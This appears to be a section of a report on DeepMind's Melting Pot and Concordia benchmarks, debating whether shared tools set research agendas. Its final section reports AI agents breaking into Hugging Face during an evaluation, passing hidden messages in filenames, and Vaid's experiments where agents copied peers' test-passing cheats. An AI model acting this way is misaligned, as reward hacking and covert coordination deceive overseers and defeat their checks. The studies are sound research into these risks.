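Most claims about the tools' influence are hard to establish because researchers might have made the same choices without them. A researcher who picks Clean Up in 2026, for example, might have picked it even if Melting Pot had never existed. Clean Up and Commons Harvest are both older than Melting Pot, and an open-source package from 2019 already offered versions of both. Guo, Shi and colleagues trace the idea behind Commons Harvest to laboratory experiments with people in 2010, and its use with multiple learning agents to a 2017 paper by DeepMind researchers.

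Even so, Google DeepMind could still have influenced the researcher. Leibo and Edward Hughes helped make the 2019 package, and Leibo co-wrote the 2017 paper. Comparing the field before and after Melting Pot's release would at best measure the effect of the suite, and would miss the influence these people already had.

Outside researchers reused the games, some adopted the contest's protocol, and the faster rewrites left out the background populations. But nobody can measure how many researchers would have studied language earlier, worked with human participants or designed their own social dilemmas without these tools. Nor can anyone tell how much of this research would never have happened without free software, or whether GovSim and CoopEval would have looked different without Melting Pot and Concordia as points of comparison.

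A better estimate of what the contests changed would need a comparison group, such as people who registered but never submitted an agent. Comparing their later work with that of entrants would still give only a rough estimate, because the two groups probably differed in motivation from the start.

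## Shared tools as partnership or as agenda setting

Google DeepMind's researchers built the two suites, a charity and several universities helped run contests on them, and other researchers took what they found useful. The partnership and agenda-setting readings of these facts differ over how far the company's choices limited everyone else's.

### The case for partnership

Melting Pot's designers built more than 50 game worlds, trained bots for over 250 tests and released all of it for free. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), a study of how machine-learning researchers use datasets, explains that when a well-funded institution pays to make a test, researchers who could never have afforded to make it can take part. A common test also gives them a quick way to agree on which methods work better.

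For the two contests together, the Cooperative AI Foundation advertised $20,000 in prizes, as well as up to $100,000 in computing credits and $20,000 in travel grants. The credits and grants were aimed largely at people from under-represented or poorly funded groups. A doctoral student may have valued the invitation to co-author a contest report more than the money. Entrants did not need a large team to win, since all three winners of the Concordia contest competed alone.

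Outsiders helped to judge the results too, though they had ties to the project. Jakob Foerster, Vincent Conitzer and other university researchers co-wrote the 2023 contest report, which described the agents that killed bots and took their territory. Tešić and colleagues published the code and data for their reanalysis, so anyone who distrusts the official ranking can calculate a different one. A company that cared mainly about its benchmark's reputation would have had reason to keep such results quiet. But Foerster and Conitzer advise the foundation, and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind co-wrote both the contest report and the reanalysis.

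Academics already widely use free company software such as Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, as Eastwood notes in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, an article from MIT's business school. Concordia resembles these tools more than Melting Pot does. Users of PyTorch decide what counts as a good result, as do users of Concordia outside a contest, but Melting Pot comes with a score.

### The case for agenda setting

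A benchmark's designers decide what counts as success, and researchers who want their results noticed have to meet that standard. Melting Pot's designers left the bots' rewards out of the main score, and several contest teams built agents that gained by making the bots worse off. Through prizes, deadlines and a route to publication, the contests drew effort to four games and five simulations. In a poorly funded field, using a free test is also much cheaper than making one, so one company's early choices can become everybody's starting point without anyone intending it.

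No critic appears to have published this argument about Melting Pot or Concordia. The closest is the Cooperative AI Foundation's own *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (November 2025), which expresses doubt that simulated dilemmas reveal how advanced agents will behave, but doesn't name either tool or discuss who builds the simulations. The evidence for agenda setting therefore has to come from research on benchmarks in general, which mostly concerns image and text datasets.

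Koch and colleagues measured how heavily researchers concentrate on a few datasets. From Papers With Code, a public catalogue, they took 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets across 133 research tasks. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes. If $x_i$ is the number of times researchers used dataset $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average for the task's $n$ datasets, the version they used (with a correction for small samples) is

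$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n(n-1)\bar{x}}$$

The coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they use only one. Suppose a task has four datasets, one with 70 uses and three with 10 each. The average is 25 and the differences between datasets, counting each pair twice, add up to 360, so the coefficient is 360 / (2 × 4 × 3 × 25) = 0.60. The median coefficient across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the size and age of each task.

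They also found that datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset uses. They argue that this gives a few companies, governments and universities a way to shape the field's agenda, but say that showing this empirically was beyond the scope of their study. Their figures show which datasets researchers converged on, but not which questions researchers dropped in doing so.

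Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to the claims made for popular benchmarks such as ImageNet, which tests recognising objects in photographs, and GLUE, which tests language skills. They argue that no finite set of examples can measure an ability as general as understanding language. GLUE's makers chose its tasks without a guiding theory of what language understanding requires. They started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and narrowed them down partly by licensing and file format.

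This criticism fits some claims about Melting Pot better than others. Leibo and colleagues wanted to cover the "full breadth" of strategic situations that researchers commonly study in multi-agent reinforcement learning. That is a more modest aim than covering social life, and 50 games may come reasonably close to it, although a suite that covers what a field already studies will also leave out what the field has overlooked. The contest report's statement that Melting Pot measures cooperative intelligence is a much broader claim, and the contest used only four of the games.

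Raji and colleagues mostly leave games aside, but one of their historical examples resembles this case. In the 1960s, AI researchers concentrated on chess and the search methods that won at it, and neglected other problems and approaches. Emily Denton and Alex Hanna, who co-wrote both papers making these criticisms, worked at Google Research.

Money and staff give companies another advantage. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson compared industry with universities in a 2023 paper in *Science*. Eastwood reports that about 70% of people with a PhD in AI go into industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier, and that industry's models are 29 times larger than academic ones on average. Google spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, a hundred times the foundation's founding commitment. Ahmed told Eastwood that if industry's benchmarks prevail, "postdoctoral work is more likely to follow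 industry's lead".

The *Science* paper supports that worry less directly than the article suggests. Ahmed and colleagues counted who built the best-performing model on each of 20 benchmarks, and they included models that companies built with universities. Eastwood writes that leading benchmarks come from industry 91% of the time, but the figure describes who built the top models, and a company's model can lead on a benchmark that a university created.

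*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 for company funding. The share of papers with such funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of company-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also tended to cite one another.

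Companies may pick researchers who were already doing well, so these figures don't show that company money made others follow. The method also can't detect influence through free software, because a university group that installs Melting Pot has no grant to acknowledge. The researchers left out NeurIPS, the conference that hosted both contests, because their database didn't cover it.

The general evidence makes agenda setting plausible. Whether it happened with these tools depends on four more specific disagreements.

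### Would the work have happened anyway?

When it launched Melting Pot, Google DeepMind (2021) wrote that nobody had yet built a systematic benchmark for how well agents' social abilities carry over to new situations. The company had an interest in saying so, but the claim does match what Melting Pot added, which was hundreds of tests with unfamiliar bots. The Clean Up and Commons Harvest environments already existed.

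Outside researchers have mostly used the games without the bots, which weakens the case for seeing the shared tools as either partnership or agenda setting. The more of this research would have happened anyway, the less the tools helped or influenced it.

The contests depended more heavily on Google DeepMind. In 2023 the foundation had its own donor and could have chosen another environment, but it would have struggled to find one with dozens of games and ready-made bots. By 2024 it had more choice, including Welfare Diplomacy, which two of the organisers had helped create, but the contest still used Concordia. The organisers may have had good reason, since Concordia can stage many kinds of situation and Welfare Diplomacy is a single game.

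### Could outsiders change the measure?

Anyone can change the score in their own copy, but a new measure has little effect until other people adopt it. Koch and colleagues found a similar problem across machine learning, where researchers kept making new datasets but often used familiar ones from other tasks. In a typical task, researchers had made 62.5% of the datasets for that task, but they used datasets from other tasks 57.8% of the time. In image generation, the most extreme case, only 7.49% of papers used a dataset designed for that purpose.

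In half of the language tasks, by contrast, researchers borrowed datasets less than 27.4% of the time. Koch and colleagues suggest that language datasets may be easier to make, and the same could be true of social simulations. A new text scenario for language models takes much less work to make than a game world with trained bots, which may be one reason people started using GovSim and CoopEval so quickly.

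Some people outside Google DeepMind had a direct say in the contests' measures. Five of the nine organisers in 2023 and half of the 14 in 2024 worked elsewhere. They accepted the focal return as the measure for the first contest and criticised it afterwards. The formal protocol for 2024 counted cooperators instead, but the contest software again used individual returns.

A small group that included academics and the foundation's staff could therefore revise the measure, at least on paper, while contestants could only complain afterwards. This is consistent with both a partnership among the organisers and their setting the agenda for everyone else.

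### What does leaving cost?

OpenAI's Gym shows that researchers can keep using a company's standard after the company stops maintaining it. OpenAI released Gym in 2016 as a common way to connect reinforcement-learning agents to their environments. The agent's program sends an action and gets back an observation and a reward, so researchers can switch environments without rewriting the agent. Gym became a standard, but OpenAI gradually stopped working on it. Outside developers took over maintenance in 2021. The next year, the Farama Foundation, a nonprofit, moved development to a copy called Gymnasium, which most users could adopt with small changes to their code.

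The new maintainers also improved the standard by replacing Gym's single end-of-episode signal with two, one for when the agent fails and one for when time runs out. They separated these cases because treating a time limit as a failure distorts what the agent learns.

Melting Pot's licence would allow a similar handover, and the Farama Foundation has already published an adapter for running Melting Pot through Farama's multi-agent interface. But Gym had far more users, and so more potential maintainers. It also standardised only the connection between agent and environment, and left others to decide what to test and how to score it. A nonprofit that took over Melting Pot would have to decide which bots to add and whether their welfare should count towards the score. If the Cooperative AI Foundation took on the job, those decisions would fall to an organisation with two trustees and three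 advisers from Google DeepMind.

Gym also doesn't show what would happen if a company wanted to keep control of its tool, because OpenAI had lost interest. An open licence would let others copy the tool, but the company could keep improving the original and hiring the people who understood it best.

For most researchers, leaving Melting Pot or Concordia has been fairly easy. The foundation has paid for rival tests, so they don't lose funding. Their results are harder to compare with earlier ones, but few outsiders report the standard scores anyway. Leaving is harder for somebody who has written a thousand lines of code for a Concordia simulation, or who wants a place in the next contest. Koch and colleagues add a less visible obstacle, that researchers use recognisable benchmarks to make their work look legitimate. A student with an unfamiliar test has to persuade reviewers that the test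 is sound before they will consider the results.

### Does a young field need one test?

If every group invents its own social dilemma, researchers cannot tell whether results differ because of the agents or the games. Koch and colleagues call some concentration on a benchmark "necessary and healthy", partly because many people have to use a test before anyone knows whether it is good. In the 2023 contest, for example, dozens of teams tried to maximise the focal return, which is how the organisers learned that it rewarded exploitation.

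The opposing argument is that researchers still disagree about what cooperative intelligence is, so settling on a score now could make a mistaken definition standard. The foundation's post on agent properties, also published on the discussion site LessWrong as *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, gives reasons to distrust any single simulation. Results from simple games are easy to interpret but hard to generalise, while in complex games it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Language models' behaviour also depends on the wording of a story as well as its incentives, and may change if they detect that they are being tested.

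The post also warns that apparent cooperation may come from incompetence, because the models of the time were not very good at pursuing goals. The warning is somewhat dated, since five of the six models in Tewolde's work consistently defected in one-off dilemmas, as a competent selfish player would. But it is still a reasonable objection to the scores from the 2024 contest, which used a small model that sometimes lost track of its task.

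The foundation's post recommends studying separate properties of agents instead, such as whether an agent keeps a commitment at a cost to itself, or prefers to finish ahead of others even when everyone ends up worse off. Researchers would measure how strongly an agent has each property and, separately, how that property affects a group. They could then check their predictions in simulations. Under this plan, researchers would still use Concordia for experiments, but no longer to decide which agents cooperate best.

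Researchers could follow Gym and compromise between one test and none by agreeing on how software components connect but not on a score. Such an agreement saves work and is easy to revise. Concordia has moved in this direction since the contest, with interchangeable parts and separate engines. The foundation has encouraged both approaches. Its blog publicised Concordia 2.0 in August 2025 and published the post on agent properties three months later.

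### Agents that cooperate in cheating

Both contests treated cooperation as something to encourage, but agents can also cooperate against the people they work for. Suppose a lake authority limits the catch of the two skippers from the fishing example, and each earns 3 by obeying. If they sign each other's false logbooks, each earns 4 and a village downstream loses 5. The skippers' joint earnings rise from 6 to 8. Both would get the highest score on a measure that counts cooperators, since each kept the bargain. With the village included, the total falls from 6 to 3.

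*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), by William Anderson, a research strategist at the foundation, describes how OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents left each other hidden messages in filenames and shared ways of breaking in, and at least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subordinates of other agents played an important part in making them so deferential. If that is right, training the agents to cooperate contributed to their unwanted cooperation in the break-in.

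It is hard to tell from the incident how much the agents influenced one another because, as Anderson notes, the ones that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested such influence directly in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played, and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

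Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so a correct program was certain to fail. The instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if the agent couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit the correct program and fail, or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file with their teammates' earlier programs, usually labelled as accepted or rejected.

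The table combines results from several experiments with the same model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| **Only their own task** | 7% |
| **Teammates' honest work** | 4% |
| **A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted** | 94% |
| **An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision** | 68% |
| **A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected** | 34% |

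Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but much less when the record marked a cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

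The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and in the large networks, no agent cheated on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, used only one kind of programming task, and ran about 80% of the agents on a single model. The agents may have copied a cheat because it showed them how to pass, not because it seemed permitted. The labels' strong effect suggests that permission mattered, but many agents copied even rejected cheats, so seeing how to pass probably mattered too.

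These agents imitated one another more than they cooperated, since each could have cheated alone, without relying on a partner to keep a promise. The study is therefore good evidence that misconduct spreads through groups, but weaker evidence about conspiracies such as the skippers' false logbooks.

Vaid's experiments used neither Melting Pot nor Concordia, but two of the tools' designers, Leibo and Vezhnevets, have also worked on the subject. They co-wrote a 2026 case study of cheating and whistleblowing in groups of research agents. According to Vaid, some agents in the study reported cheating to the group but had no means of stopping it.

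Concordia could support a version of Vaid's experiment, because its agents can read rules and see what others have written. A dozen skippers could file weekly catch reports under rules that forbid false figures, with a faulty scale that makes every honest report fail inspection. A noticeboard would show last week's reports and the inspector's verdicts. The experimenter would change the verdict on one false report and count how many skippers copy that report, then run the same skippers alone for comparison. Ordinary code should count the copies, since a language model acting as game master might miss a well-written lie.

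Melting Pot would need more changes. Its agents receive no written instructions, so a designer would have to teach them a prohibition during training, for example by penalising them for eating from a marked tree. In the test, one bot would eat from that tree without punishment while six focal agents watched. The software already tracks who eats what. But focal agents don't learn during a test, so they could follow the bot's example only if training had already taught them to respond to what others do. Agapiou and colleagues suggested using the bots' returns to detect harm to bystanders. That would help here only if some of the bots were bystanders rather than accomplices.

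Both adaptations would also need a different score. An agent that refuses every joint plan would never join a conspiracy, but it would be useless as a partner. Tewolde wants future tests to check who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it, partly because the same arrangements might support both good and bad agreements. When he modelled a population in which the more successful language models spread, the average score under contracts rose from 0.801 to 0.999. A price-fixing ring with enforceable contracts might become just as stable. Pairing each scenario with a harmful version, as with persuasion, would help here too, because the bargain would harm the village in only one of the two.
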